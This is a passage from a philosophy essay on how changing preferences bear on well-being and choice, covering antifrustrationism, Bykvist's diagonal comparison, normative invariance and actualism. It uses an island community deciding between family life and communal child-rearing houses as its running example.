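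Zinke argues, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, that a person's preference that nobody tamper with her desires doesn't protect them from a utilitarian who wants to replace them, because he can change that preference first. If another preference protects that one, he should start with the higher one. A preference that nobody interfere with any preference, including itself, would be harder to avoid violating. But he could still make up for violating it by creating enough satisfied desires of other kinds.

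The extreme case is what Zinke calls the *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and replaces it with strong preferences for whatever happens to be true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the machine makes Ann passionately want it to be even. A theory that counts only the total of satisfied preferences implies that we should connect everyone to the machine.

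Zinke doesn't rule out changing people's preferences. If your teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, it may be kind to encourage her interest in painting. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's existing preferences when we can and change only those we can't. The islanders' preference for family life is easy to satisfy, so this rule would protect it. But a theory that values only satisfied preferences gives no reason to put existing ones first. Zinke suspects that the reason would have to come from something else, such as respect for people's autonomy.

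*The Desire Machine* proposes a different solution to the problem raised by a similar machine. It treats desires as fitting or unfitting, much as fear is fitting when something could harm you, and gives a satisfied desire more weight the more desirable its object is. A person who has come to want all the world's injustices then gains little when that desire is satisfied. But this doesn't settle the island case, where the dispute is about whether the houses are desirable.

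### Desires that lapse and ideals that don't

Zinke's strategy of first changing the protective preference assumes that a preference no longer counts once its holder has lost it. This is plausible for the many desires that are *conditional on their own persistence*. When you plan to have coffee after lunch, for example, you probably want it only if you will still want it then. If the desire disappears at noon, you lose nothing by going without.

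Other desires have no such condition. Rabinowicz's curious woman wants to understand relativity whether or not she still wants to later. Someone may want the rainforest to survive even if people stop caring about it. Such desires are *ideals*, like Bykvist's example of the wish to be honest in later life. A drug that removed such a desire would neither satisfy it nor make it lapse. From the standpoint of the person deciding whether to take it, the drug would make things worse.

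The distinction explains why the pill threatens some of Arneson's attachments more than others. If he wants to go mountain biking only as long as he enjoys it, he can lose that desire without much regret. But he presumably wants to stand by Sam even if he stops feeling like it, since being loyal only for as long as one wants to be falls short of loyalty.

The islanders' objections to the common houses may likewise be habits or ideals. But an objection isn't correct just because it is an ideal, since a slaveholder who refuses a pill that would turn him against owning people may also be defending an ideal.

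We also can't simply judge every change by the desires that came before it, as the earlier example of the six-year-old who finds adult life dull shows. *The Desire Machine* makes the same objection. The objection is weaker if we treat many childhood desires as conditional, but a child can also hold an ideal, such as never leaving his village.

### Giving no credit for new desires

Some philosophers accept that satisfaction matters but deny that creating a satisfied desire makes anything better. Christoph Fehige asks us to imagine that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. It is hard to believe that we have done her a favour, since we have only satisfied a desire that we created.

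Fehige's explanation, which he calls *antifrustrationism*, is that frustrated desires are bad but satisfied ones are never good in themselves. Peter Singer describes this kind of view as treating a new desire like a debt, which satisfying the desire only pays off. On this view, Kate ends up where she started. So does Parfit's addict, if we ignore the regret, because each dose cancels the craving before it. Similarly, however strongly people loved the common houses, their satisfied desires would add no value to the new world.

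This view has severe implications, which Fehige accepts. Dietz explains that a life in which every wish came true would be no better than never having been born, and a single unsatisfied wish would make a life worse than that. An island full of people who got everything they wanted would be no better than an uninhabited one. Dietz adds that antifrustrationism doesn't really express the thought that we should serve the desires people already have. It replaces a good to be produced, satisfaction, with an evil to be avoided, frustration. If desires stop counting once they are gone, we could avoid the evil by erasing every desire that was hard to satisfy, which is half of what Zinke's machine does.

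St. Jules prefers a *preference-affecting view*, which adopts Barry's neutrality about creating satisfied desires. It is modelled on person-affecting views in population ethics, whose supporters favour making people happy but are neutral about creating happy people. The simplest versions count only desires that exist now, or only those that will exist whatever we choose. St. Jules rejects both restrictions and thinks new desires can matter, but not as a reason to create more of them.

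The table compares three ways of treating new desires. It presents the satisfaction view in its usual additive form, which counts frustrated desires against a life.

| View | Create a desire and satisfy it | Create a desire and frustrate it | Satisfy a desire that will exist anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction view | Better | Worse | Better |
| Antifrustrationism | No better | Worse | Better |
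| Counting only desires that will exist whatever we choose | No better | No worse | Better |

The "no worse" entry in the bottom row helps explain why someone would want a less restrictive version. If we gave Kate a desperate wish for a blue tree but left the tree red, we would surely have harmed her.

On St. Jules's view, forcing the pill on Arneson would be worse for him, even if it gave him more satisfaction. The new tastes could not outweigh the attachments he would lose, because without the pill, nobody would ever have those tastes or miss satisfying them. St. Jules allows an exception if Arneson would suffer so much without the pill that he would come to wish he had taken it. St. Jules thinks the example may become practical if it becomes possible to reprogram conscious artificial minds.

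A compromise would count both the lost attachments and the new satisfaction, but require a large gain to justify the change. St. Jules thinks this still imposes too much on people, because tastes that were easy enough to satisfy would justify taking Sam away. But rejecting the compromise also has a drawback. St. Jules expects preference-affecting views to give less weight to preventing human extinction, because they do not count the absence of future people's good lives as a loss.

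### What a child comes to want

Most of the desires that make life worthwhile were once new. Parents play music to a baby who has no wish to hear any, and ten years later she loves playing the cello and would hate to give it up. It seems that they have given her something good, and not just created a desire and then satisfied it. Dietz gives the milder example of introducing a friend to a hobby or dish they will come to love. He also points out that a newborn has no significant desires about the distant future. If only existing desires count, it is hard to explain why dying in infancy deprives her of so much.

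A defender could say that the cello lessons are good because they satisfy the parents' existing wish for their daughter to love something. But this doesn't explain why the lessons seem good for her. A better reply is that the cello brings her pleasure, skill and friends, while Parfit's drug only ends a craving. If that is why the cases differ, a new desire is worth having for what comes with it, and satisfying it may add little by itself. The islanders would then need to know what life in the houses was like, not just that people preferred it.

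Dietz uses another example to show how hard it is to deny that satisfying new desires has any value. A hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, giving her the book now would benefit her. A friend who knew about the hypnosis in advance could also benefit her by ordering the book early. But if getting the book makes her life go better, it seems that a hypnotist who gave her the desire and then the book would benefit her as well.

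One solution is to say that a new desire doesn't count for the person deciding whether to create it, but does count for everyone else. The hypnotist could not then claim in advance to be doing the woman a favour, though the friend could correctly say that he was. The founders of the common houses could not count the love people would come to feel for the houses as a benefit, but neighbours on another island could. Dietz finds it odd that how well someone's life goes should depend on who is asking. He adds that if the woman had no control over the hypnosis, she would have to regard it as a benefit even beforehand.

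Dale Dorsey tries to avoid this by separating what a person has reason to do from what would make her better off. In his example, an athlete could pursue his Olympic ambitions with mixed success or take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the pill would leave the athlete better off overall, but says the athlete has reason to promote what he wants independently of taking it. Dietz replies that if we think taking the pill would be a tragedy, as Dorsey does, we probably don't believe it would leave the athlete better off. If we did believe that, it would be hard to see why his own interests gave him no reason to take it.

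The island's small children are more like the baby than the athlete, because they have no view yet about family life or common houses. Adults will shape what the children come to want in either world, so leaving things as they are also creates new desires. If we ignore every desire that depends on the choice, we ignore what these children would want in either world. Only the desires that exist either way would count, and those belong mostly to the adults who are voting. Their dislike of the houses would then settle how their grandchildren should live, although the grandchildren might never share it.

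## Comparing worlds by the attitudes held in each

Bykvist proposes counting both present and later values, but using each only to evaluate the world in which people hold it. He developed the theory for the well-being of a single person, where it is easiest to follow.

### Two choices that preferences do not settle

The philosopher choosing between Oxford and Sweden, as before, will prefer whichever life he takes up, and the unmarried man whichever he rejects. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and find that his own falls short. If he stays single, he will have less exacting standards and wish he had married. Bykvist's numbers fit the two stories like this:

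| Career | Towards Oxford | Towards Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if he goes to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Attitudes if he goes to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

| Marriage | Towards marriage | Towards single life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if he marries | −2 | 0 |
| Attitudes if he stays single | 8 | 6 |

Neither man can find the better life by asking which life he will prefer, because the answer depends on which life he leads. The problem also affects theories that require a good life to be both worthwhile and welcome to the person living it. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, only the man's preferences can break the tie, and those depend on which life he chooses.

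### How two plausible principles conflict

Bykvist argues that two principles many people would accept contradict each other, which is a more serious problem than instability. According to *World-Bound Well-Being*, a life is good for someone if and only if she would favour it while leading it. According to *Dominance*, one life is better for someone than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

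Suppose a woman can live in the country or in the city. In the country she would be neutral about her life there, and she would dislike the thought of the city. In the city she would enjoy her life, but she would think of the country even more fondly. The story is invented, but the numbers are Bykvist's:

| | Towards country life | Towards city life |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes if she lives in the country | 0 | −2 |
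| Attitudes if she lives in the city | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. If she lived in the country, she would not favour her life (0). By World-Bound Well-Being, country life is not good for her.
2. If she lived in the city, she would favour her life (6). By the same principle, city life is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so country life is not better.
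4. But she would prefer the country wherever she lived, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. By Dominance, country life is better.

The argument doesn't rely on comparing numbers across the two rows, so even someone who doubts that we can compare the feelings of a person's different possible selves has to give up one of the principles.

### Repairs that fail

Counting only the attitudes that each possible self would have if she were fully informed and reasoned well does not guarantee that the selves will agree, because what an informed person wants still depends on her character, which a career or a marriage can change. Telling each self how the others would feel removes the conflict only when she wants things on the condition that she will go on wanting them. Defining ideal attitudes as those that match what is objectively desirable would guarantee agreement, but the attitudes would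 then add nothing to the comparison. They could not even break ties, because a person with ideal attitudes would be indifferent between two equally desirable lives.

Another response is to relativise the value of each life to a set of attitudes. Neither life is good by the woman's country attitudes, both are good by her city attitudes, and the country life is better by either set. These statements are consistent, but they only restate the table, and she wanted to know which life would be better for her. Bykvist regards this kind of answer as a last resort.

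Judging lives by a person's actual attitudes causes problems on either reading of "actual". If it means the attitudes she has in whichever life she ends up leading, the fiddler's life is better for the philosopher only if he becomes a fiddler. In the marriage case, single life would be better for the man if he married, but not if he stayed single. Bykvist finds this unacceptable, and it also makes the theory hard to use in making decisions. If "actual" always refers to the attitudes people have in our world, the standard stays the same whichever life she leads. But the theory then judges a life in which she would be very different by tastes she would not have, which defeats the purpose of basing well-being on attitudes. It also gives no way to compare two possible lives for a child who was never conceived, since she has no actual attitudes.

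Economists might prefer to keep Dominance and drop World-Bound Well-Being, so that only comparisons matter. Suppose that in one life a woman would rate both lives at −20, and in the other she would rate both at 20. She would be indifferent between them in each life, so a purely comparative theory implies that they are equally good for her, although she would detest the first and love the second. She would have no regrets in either, so regret can't explain why the second seems better.

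Dominance can also lead in a circle when there are three lives to choose from:

| Life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | C, A, B |
| B | A, B, C |
| C | B, C, A |

Suppose someone prefers life A to life B whether she leads A or B. By Dominance, A is better than B. If she also prefers B to C whether she leads B or C, and C to A whether she leads C or A, then B is better than C and C is better than A. Her ranking in each life is consistent, but Dominance produces a cycle in which no life is best.

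A more democratic repair is to add up each column, so that every possible self's attitude to every life counts. This changes the result for the islanders, because their present rejection of the houses (−4) is now included. In the first version of their table, the present world's column adds up to 7 (6 + 1) and the new world's to 5 (−4 + 9), so they should stay as they are.

But adding columns gives a strange result for the woman who would detest one life and love the other, since both columns add up to 0. It also makes the ranking of two lives depend on irrelevant possibilities. In another of Bykvist's cases, a person would rate one life at 0 and another at 20 whichever of them she led, so the second is clearly better for her. If she could also have led a third life, in which she would have rated the first at 50 and the second at 5, the totals become 50 and 45. The first life then ranks higher,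 although neither the first two lives nor her attitudes in them have changed.

In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) rejected a similar sum because he saw no reason to care what other possible versions of himself would think of his life. For every mistake he might have made, there is a possible version of him who made it, and he called these versions, taken together, "a pretty shabby lot". This objection is weaker in the island case, where the people who rate the houses at −4 actually exist and have to vote.

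The philosopher Dennis McKerlie suggested taking regret into account. Suppose a person would rate either of two lives at 5 if she led it, but if she led the second, she would rate the first at 10. It seems better to lead the first and have nothing to regret. One simple way to reflect this is to take the rating she would give each life if she led it, then subtract the amount by which she would rate her favourite alternative higher.

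To show what can go wrong, Bykvist returns to the person who rates one life at 0 and another at 20 whichever she leads. If she leads the second life, she can also imagine a blissful third life, which she rates at 100, but if she leads the first, she is indifferent to the third. The first life now scores −20 (0 − 20) and the second −60 (20 − 80). So the life she would love scores lower than the one she would feel nothing about, merely because she can imagine bliss that may not be available to anyone.

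He also thinks that regret doesn't need to be counted separately. In McKerlie's example, someone is content with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book that did justice to his best ideas. If we ask how much he favours his life as a whole, regret included, his answer already takes the regret into account. This reply seems right for regret that a person feels. Someone who ranks another life higher without feeling regret has merely missed a good, which isn't itself bad.

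### The diagonal comparison

Bykvist keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. To compare two lives, we ask how much a person would favour or disfavour each if she led it. In the table, we read only the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

| Choice | Numbers on the diagonal | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford or Sweden | 0 and 8 | Sweden |
| Marriage or single life | −2 and 6 | Single life |
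| Country or city | 0 and 6 | City |
| Islanders, first version: present or new world | 6 and 9 | New world |
| Islanders, second version: present or new world | 6 and 3 | Present world |

The verdicts don't depend on which life the person goes on to lead, and there is a verdict even when both options are self-endorsing or neither is.

However, the diagonal comparison gives no role to later endorsement. In the second version, people in the new world would prefer it to the old one, and it still loses. If the 1 in the bottom row of the first version were replaced with 20, people in the common houses would still favour their life at 9, but they would wish that the islanders had kept their families. The new world would still win by 9 to 6, even without later endorsement. So the theory supports the idea that people's attitudes are part of what makes a life good, but what matters is their attitude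 to the life they have, not whether they are glad that it replaced another.

Bricker, whose account of prudence anticipated the diagonal comparison, gives an example that shows why this might be an advantage. A pill would make a man the willing slave of a wicked master. His life would be miserable by his own standards, but the pill would also make him always prefer what happens to what might have happened. Without it, he would have a life he favoured. If prudence required only that each version of the man rank his own life first, taking the pill would be perfectly prudent. The diagonal comparison instead sets his misery as a slave against his contentment as a free man, and so ranks the life without the pill higher.

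Bricker also imagines a philosopher who could teach in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. The idea of country living appals him, but if he moved to Wyoming, he would soon prefer a rodeo to a symphony and be far more satisfied than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker concludes that the philosopher should go, and that it is irrelevant what he would have thought of Wyoming if he had stayed in New York. Bykvist draws the same conclusion.

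McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, agrees with Bykvist that someone choosing between two possible future selves should create the one with more well-being. They disagree about what well-being includes. In one of Bykvist's examples, a man would prefer being married whether or not he married, but he would hate his life if married and love it if single. Bykvist thinks he should obviously stay single. McKerlie suspects this verdict may rest on a belief that comparative preferences don't count when they conflict with how much someone favours or disfavours the life he has.

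In an example this extreme, that belief is hard to distinguish from the weaker belief that comparative preferences matter a little and hatred matters much more. If the weaker belief is true, comparative preferences could still decide close cases. The islanders' choice is closer, so they would need to know which belief is true.

### Comparing how strongly different selves feel

The signs of the attitudes alone settle all three individual choices in the table. A life that someone favours beats one that he is indifferent to or dislikes, and Bykvist sees no difficulty in comparing attitudes of different kinds across possible selves. The islanders, however, would favour their own world in every case, with strengths of 6 and 9, or 6 and 3, so the comparison depends entirely on the strength of their attitudes.

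Bykvist defends such comparisons by pointing out that we make them constantly. We say that a certain woman loves her husband more than a certain man loves his wife, and we usually understand each other even if we disagree about what makes such claims true. He adds that to favour something may just be to prefer it to something one is neutral about. Comparing how strongly two selves favour their lives would then mean comparing the sizes of two preferences, so anyone who already compares the sizes of different selves' preferences has no special reason to object. But this argument only shows that his critics may have the same problem. It does not supply the common unit that the islanders need.

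Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that in many big decisions there is no such comparison to make. Suppose Simone is deciding whether to have a child, and each of her possible future selves would strongly prefer the life she had. One could try to compare how well each self's preferences are satisfied by scoring the options from 0 for the one she likes least to 1 for the one she likes most. If the scale includes only the two lives, each self gives her own life a 1, and every such choice is a tie. If it includes other possibilities, the result depends on how wide a range each self considers. A mother who dreams of winning a Nobel Prize might give her life 0.6, and a childless woman who has never considered it might give hers 0.9, though they are equally pleased with their lives.

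Baumann argues that comparing happiness doesn't avoid the difficulty, because happiness depends on a person's sophistication, her standards and the limits of her experience. He concludes that in many of the most important decisions neither option is better. His conclusion seems too sceptical when one self would be desperate and the other would thrive, but it is much more plausible when both would be content, as they would be in the two worlds of the islanders' table.

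Another method, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, is to ask an islander whether she would rather be a mother who loves family life or a nurse who loves the common houses, imagining in each case that she would have that person's tastes. But she has to answer by some standard. If she uses her present one, she may choose the mother because she thinks the nurse has lost something. People in the houses could choose the nurse by similar reasoning, and the original disagreement would remain.

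### When the other world is the future

The diagonal comparison stays the same however much the present islanders dislike the houses, even if their −4 were −400. Bykvist defends this by arguing that if one self is no better informed, more rational or more autonomous than the other, her distaste for a life is no reason to think it worse for the self who would lead it and love it. This is persuasive about how good a life is for the person living it, but the islanders also have wishes about what happens after them, and these matter for a different reason.

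In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist (2022) applies the diagonal comparison to periods within one life. How good a period is for someone depends only on how she regards it at the time. A child who hates her poverty and longs for a better future is no better off as a child because that future will come. But getting the life she always wanted makes her life *as a whole* better, even though it doesn't make any one period better. Here Bykvist does count attitudes off the diagonal, because both periods are real parts of one life.

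Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, thinks he should count them for the separate periods too. In Moreno's example, a woman owns a watch when she is young and a ring when she is old:

| | Owning the watch when young | Owning the ring when old |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes when young | 10 | −5 |
| Attitudes when old | −3 | 7 |

The −5 could mean that she would dislike having a ring now. In that case she doesn't object to her older self wearing one. Or it could mean that she hates that she will wear a ring one day. That future fact frustrates a wish she has when young, and Moreno sees no good reason to leave it out when we ask how well off she is at that age. On this account, the diagonal comparison seems obvious only because we tend to imagine attitudes of the first kind, like a young person's love of grapes, which doesn't include a wish that she eat them at eighty.

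Moreno then separates the question of how well off the woman is when young from the question of how good the later period is for her, given everything she ever thinks about it. We answer the first by adding the top row, which gives 5, and the second by adding the right-hand column, which gives 2. The diagonal comparison gives 10 for the early period and 7 for the later one, and Moreno thinks it answers neither question.

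Bykvist has a partial answer. A young woman who dreads the ring feels that dread now, so it should already lower her view of her present life. But this doesn't cover someone who has firm wishes about the future and rarely thinks about it.

Moreno's objection has little force in the career case. If the philosopher goes to Sweden, the Oxford life never happens, so his opinion of it is about something merely possible. The islanders' new world, however, would follow their present one, although the attitude table treats the two as alternatives. A grandmother who gives the houses −4 may mean only that she would hate to live in one, and then her opinion has little to do with her grandchildren's lives. More probably she means that she doesn't want her grandchildren to grow up in one. If the islanders switch, that wish is about something that will happen. On Moreno's account its frustration makes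 her worse off today, and on Bykvist's it can make her life as a whole worse. Neither account gives any reason to think that the grandchildren will have worse lives, but the switch would be bad for her in a way that the diagonal leaves out.

### People who are easily pleased

If what matters is how much people favour the life they have, lowering a person's standards can improve his life. Bricker considers a *complacency pill*, which would leave someone completely satisfied with whatever happened to him. Without the pill, he would find such contentment abhorrent, but the diagonal comparison leaves out that opinion and so seems to imply that he should take the pill.

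Bricker answers that he would doubt whether the contented person was still him. In his view, a sharp enough break in someone's preferences is much like death, so taking the pill would be a kind of suicide. This can't be the whole answer, because the philosopher who learns to love rodeos also changes a great deal, and Bricker approves of that change. He allows that being the same person may be a matter of degree, but then a pill that worked slowly over thirty years might escape the objection. The answer doesn't help with the island case, because people born in the houses would be new people whatever their standards were.

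Bykvist has two safeguards. He assumes that attitudes count only if they are suitably informed, rational and autonomous, which might exclude attitudes produced by the pill. This condition would be less likely to exclude attitudes produced by an upbringing that taught children to want little and let them question the lesson. He also allows for theories that compare attitudes only between equally worthwhile lives, which would rule out trading a rich life for a contented but empty one. But the islanders disagree about whether life without parental devotion is as worthwhile as life with it, so they would have to settle that dispute before they could apply such a theory.

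The objection is stronger in some cases than in others. A woman who is delighted by any meal isn't worse off than a food critic who enjoys one restaurant in fifty, and most people would be happy to be like her. But when someone is easily reconciled to being beaten, her contentment troubles us because it makes mistreatment look acceptable. Similarly, if people in the common houses rated their lives at 9 because they took pleasure in small things, the islanders could accept that rating. But many islanders would think the rating failed to reflect a loss if people gave it because they had never expected anyone to love them in particular.

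People also care about which preferences they have. Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that this, together with our ability to change our minds about which preferences are good for us, undermines the idea that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. A mother might want her daughter to be demanding and somewhat frustrated instead of placid and entirely content. A defender of the diagonal comparison can reply that only the daughter has to live with those standards. But the daughter may agree with her mother, and anyone who claims she would be better off placid has to explain why she is wrong.

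### From one person to a society

Extending the theory to the island removes one obstacle but creates several others. The diagonal doesn't need the cells that stay empty for people who would be born only if the islanders switched. Bykvist makes a similar point about a person who can't grasp adult life as a child or remember childhood as an adult. We can still compare how she regards each period while living it. We could likewise compare how present islanders regard their world with how later people would regard theirs.

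But Bykvist concludes that one period was better *for the child*. If entirely different people live in the two worlds, there may be nobody for whom the new world is better. At most, the comparison could show that its inhabitants would have better lives than the present islanders. A theory of well-being does not settle whether that makes the new world better or gives anyone a reason to create it.

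The numbers also measure different things. In Bykvist's table a person rates her own life, whereas the islanders rate a way of life for everybody. A nurse who is lonely and often ill might give the common houses a 9 because she admires what they do for the children, while a cheerful colleague who thinks the system unjust gives them a 2. To apply Bykvist's theory faithfully, we would have to ask both women about their own lives, and the colleague could then give the higher rating.

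A single figure for each world also hides how the good is distributed. Suppose the houses have a hundred residents, of whom ninety rate their lives at 11 and ten rate theirs at −9. The average is 9, as in the first version of the table. Within one life, a good decade can make up for an earlier bad one because the same person lives through both. Moreno notes in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence* that adding up good and bad across different people lacks this justification. The happiness of the ninety does not benefit the ten, just as the happiness of later generations does not benefit the first parents who gave up their children.

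Population size also matters. In the second version of the table, the present world wins by 6 to 3. Suppose there are 1,000 islanders now but there would be 2,500 people in the new world. If we add up everyone's attitudes, the new world wins by 7,500 to 6,000, even though everyone in it would be less fond of life than the islanders are today. If we average the attitudes instead, the present world still wins.

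Bricker faced this choice between totals and averages within a single life, and chose averages. In his example, a man of fifty with incurable cancer can die now or live one more year in steady decline. In every year of either life, he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. The ratings add up to 5,100 for the longer life and 5,050 for the shorter, so the longer life has the higher total even though he never wants the extra year. The averages are 100 and 101, so the shorter life, which he prefers, has the higher average.

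But averages can go wrong too. If everyone on the island rose from 6 to 7 and an equal number of extra people lived at 3, the average would fall from 6 to 5, although the original islanders would be better off and the newcomers would favour their lives too. Moreno points out that Bricker's averaging principle faces a problem of this kind even within one life. Impossibility results about comparing populations show that no ranking can satisfy a certain set of plausible conditions, and she proves that one of these results also applies to comparing the lives of a single person. So an islander could not avoid these puzzles by thinking of her society as one long-lived person.

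A society must also be able to defend its standard to its members. Voorhoeve proposes that in a pluralistic society a public measure of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, cover what each person wants for herself and weight those things as she does. The diagonal comparison does this fairly well for an islander's view of her own life. But if her strongest wish for herself is to be the ancestor of families like her own, the comparison gives that wish no weight when it ranks the new world, so she could reasonably refuse to accept the result as a measure of her good.

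## Whether a choice can be made right by being made

If the islanders keep their families and never build the common houses, nobody will ever feel the approval of life there that the 9 in the attitude table represents. An islander might therefore object that the case for switching is circular, because it justifies the switch by approval that only the switch could produce.

Harman considers a principle of this kind, which the philosopher Caspar Hare pressed on her. On this principle, a fact that depends on your doing something can't justify your doing it. In particular, you can't defend a choice by citing a preference you will have only if you make it. This would explain simply why the teenage mother's future love for her child is no reason to conceive.

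Harman replies that the principle might miss some bad reasoning. Suppose someone who made a good choice would reasonably be averse to having made it, and would reasonably be glad if she had refrained. She would then prefer having refrained whatever she did. If she argued "I'll be glad I refrained, so I should refrain", she would be reasoning badly, but the principle could not explain why, since her preference would not depend on her choice. Harman's own explanation, that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, would still apply. However, her reply works only if such aversions exist, which she leaves open.

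### Benefits that depend on the act

The principle also rules out far too much. A woman with a headache takes an aspirin for the relief it will bring, and there will be no relief unless she takes it. The same is true of almost every benefit that people act to get.

A defender could say that a conditional fact justifies taking the aspirin, namely that her headache will stop if she takes it. This is true whether or not she does. But the islanders can cite a conditional fact too. If they build the houses, people will prize them, and this is true today even if nobody ever builds one.

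The principle still fails if it is restricted to preferences. A man with no interest in birds might join a birdwatching group because his friends tell him that newcomers soon love it. He will love birds only if he joins, yet the prospect of loving them seems a sensible reason to join. He already wants a pastime that absorbs him, just as the woman already wants her headache to stop. Both have a standard before they act, and the expected effect is welcome by that standard.

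The argument becomes circular when the later preference also has to supply the standard for judging the choice. Suppose an islander says, "The houses are bad by our present values, but we should judge them by our later values, because those are the ones we'll have." Her neighbour can answer that they will have those values only if they switch, and whether to switch is what they are trying to decide. Similarly, if you promise to lend someone your boat, you will have a reason to lend it, but that is no reason to make the promise.

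The objection doesn't apply to other uses of later endorsement. Someone who treats later endorsement as evidence believes that the houses have merits that would cause the approval and don't depend on it. The diagonal comparison isn't circular either, because it measures each world by the attitudes held there without assuming which world the islanders will choose. Harman notes that if a person's well-being consists in satisfied desires, the satisfaction that follows an act can help make the act right, and is not just a sign that it is.

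### Acts that are right only if someone does them

Suppose the islanders adopt the rule that the right option is the one people prefer in whichever world comes about. Switching would then be right if they switch, because people would prefer the common houses, but wrong if they stay, because people would prefer families. This rule violates *normative invariance*, the principle that whether an act is right does not depend on whether anyone performs it. Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* quotes the philosopher John Broome, who finds it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does".

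One argument for normative invariance is that we want a moral theory to help us decide what to do. Under the islanders' rule, a voter can't work out whether switching is right until she knows whether the island will switch. But once she believes that it will, or that it won't, she has nothing left to deliberate about, so the answer comes too late to help her decide.

Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of Normative Invariance*, sets out this argument but does not think it refutes every theory that violates the principle. He finds nothing paradoxical in an act's rightness depending on whether it is performed. He thinks we should reject a theory when this dependence makes it a poor guide to action, and especially when it makes the theory impossible to follow. The islanders' rule would be impossible to follow in the marriage case, where the man will prefer whichever life he has not chosen. Whether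 he married or stayed single, his choice would be wrong and the alternative would be right.

The islanders themselves could follow the rule, since they would comply with it whichever way they voted. Spencer thinks this is enough, because deliberation can rule out every option that would be wrong if chosen, and if more than one is left, a person simply has to pick. He compares this to Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two equally good bales of hay. But the comparison suits the islanders badly because, unlike the donkey, they think they have strong reasons to favour one option, the one that keeps their families. A rule that leaves them simply to pick does not take those reasons into account.

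### Choices that people would stand by

An option is *ratifiable* if a person who chose it would rank it at least as high as any alternative, by the attitudes she would then have. Decision theorists use a related test for choices that reveal something about the person choosing. In an example from Andy Egan, a man can press a button that kills every psychopath. He is confident that he isn't one, so pressing seems like a good idea. But he also believes that only a psychopath would press it. If he decided to press, he would have strong evidence that he was about to kill himself, and he would wish he had decided otherwise.

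Each world is self-endorsing in both versions of the islanders' table, so both options are ratifiable and the test permits either choice. This holds however weakly people endorse the world they end up in.

Ratifiability might still be a minimum requirement for an acceptable choice. Harman discusses Frank Arntzenius's principle that you should not do anything you will then wish you hadn't done. This forbids the man to press the button, but it also forbids both options in the marriage case and allows both on the island. Ratifiability can't be sufficient, since taking Bricker's slavery pill would be ratifiable.

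Whether the switch can be ratified also depends on whose attitudes count. The first parents to hand over their children will probably still hold their present values and wish they had voted the other way. The switch is ratifiable only if the test is based on the attitudes of the people who grow up with its results rather than those of the people who chose it.

### Decisions that reinforce themselves

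A similar problem arises when people don't know what they will do but have some expectation about it. In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) discuss a group of theories on which what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. "Ought" here means what a person ought to do given her beliefs, which can differ from what would turn out best. A hungry guest who has no idea that the canapés contain botulism ought, in this sense, to eat them.

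The islanders could arrive at such a theory by trying to be fair to both rows of their table. Suppose they weight each row by the chance that people will end up with those attitudes. If the chance of switching is *p*, the first version of the table gives:

- present world: 6 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 6 − 5*p*
- new world: −4 × (1 − *p*) + 9 × *p* = −4 + 13*p*

The two scores are equal when *p* is 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If the islanders think there is an even chance they will switch, they should stay, by 3.5 to 2.5. If they put the chance at 60 per cent, they should switch, by 3.8 to 3. In the second version of the table, where people are less fond of the houses, the threshold rises to about 83 per cent.

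The decision is therefore *self-reinforcing*, because an option looks better to the islanders the more confident they are that they will choose it. An opinion poll published the week before the vote could push them over the tipping point, and each convert would then make the switch more likely and so more attractive. Yet the islanders would learn nothing from the poll about families or common houses. The marriage case is *self-frustrating*, because marriage looks worse to the man as he becomes more certain that he will marry.

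The weighting also has an odd effect on responsibility, because it lets an islander who wants the switch make it right just by persuading everyone that it is inevitable. A sensible method would use the islanders' expectations to predict each option's consequences, but not to set the standard for judging those consequences.

### People who will exist only if we switch

After a few generations, the common houses would hold only people who would never have existed if the islanders had kept their families. On *actualist* views, only the interests or attitudes of people who actually exist, given what is done, count. Gustafsson (2024) explains in *The Need for Merely Possible People* that W. V. Quine held such a view. Quine thought that the interests of future people matter if those people will in fact exist, but that merely possible people have no claim on us.

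Actualism appeals to many philosophers because it might explain the *procreation asymmetry*. Most people think it would be wrong to create someone whose life was sure to be miserable, but few think we must create someone just because her life would be happy. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer gives the example of a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. If you don't press it, Eve will never exist to complain, whereas a miserable person you created would have a complaint.

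Spencer takes two versions of actualism from Caspar Hare's *Voices from Another World* (2007). *Strong actualism* judges every option by the interests of the people who exist given what we actually do. *Weak actualism* judges each option by the interests of the people who would exist if we chose that option. Spencer tests them on two imaginary people: Joy, who would be happy, and Misery, who would be miserable. He assumes that a happy life is better for a person than never existing and a miserable life is worse, an assumption some philosophers reject.

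Strong actualism handles Joy fairly well. If we don't create her, she has no interests that count, so we have done nothing wrong. But if we don't create Misery, she has no interests that count either, so strong actualism implies that creating her would have been permissible, which seems clearly false.

Hare raises a further objection. Suppose we have to create one of two equally miserable people. According to strong actualism, only the interests of the person we create will count, so we should have created the other. We know before we choose that we will do what we ought not to do, even though the option we ought to take is open to us. Gustafsson calls such cases *variance dilemmas*. The marriage case has the same structure, but with one person's changing attitudes in place of two people's interests.

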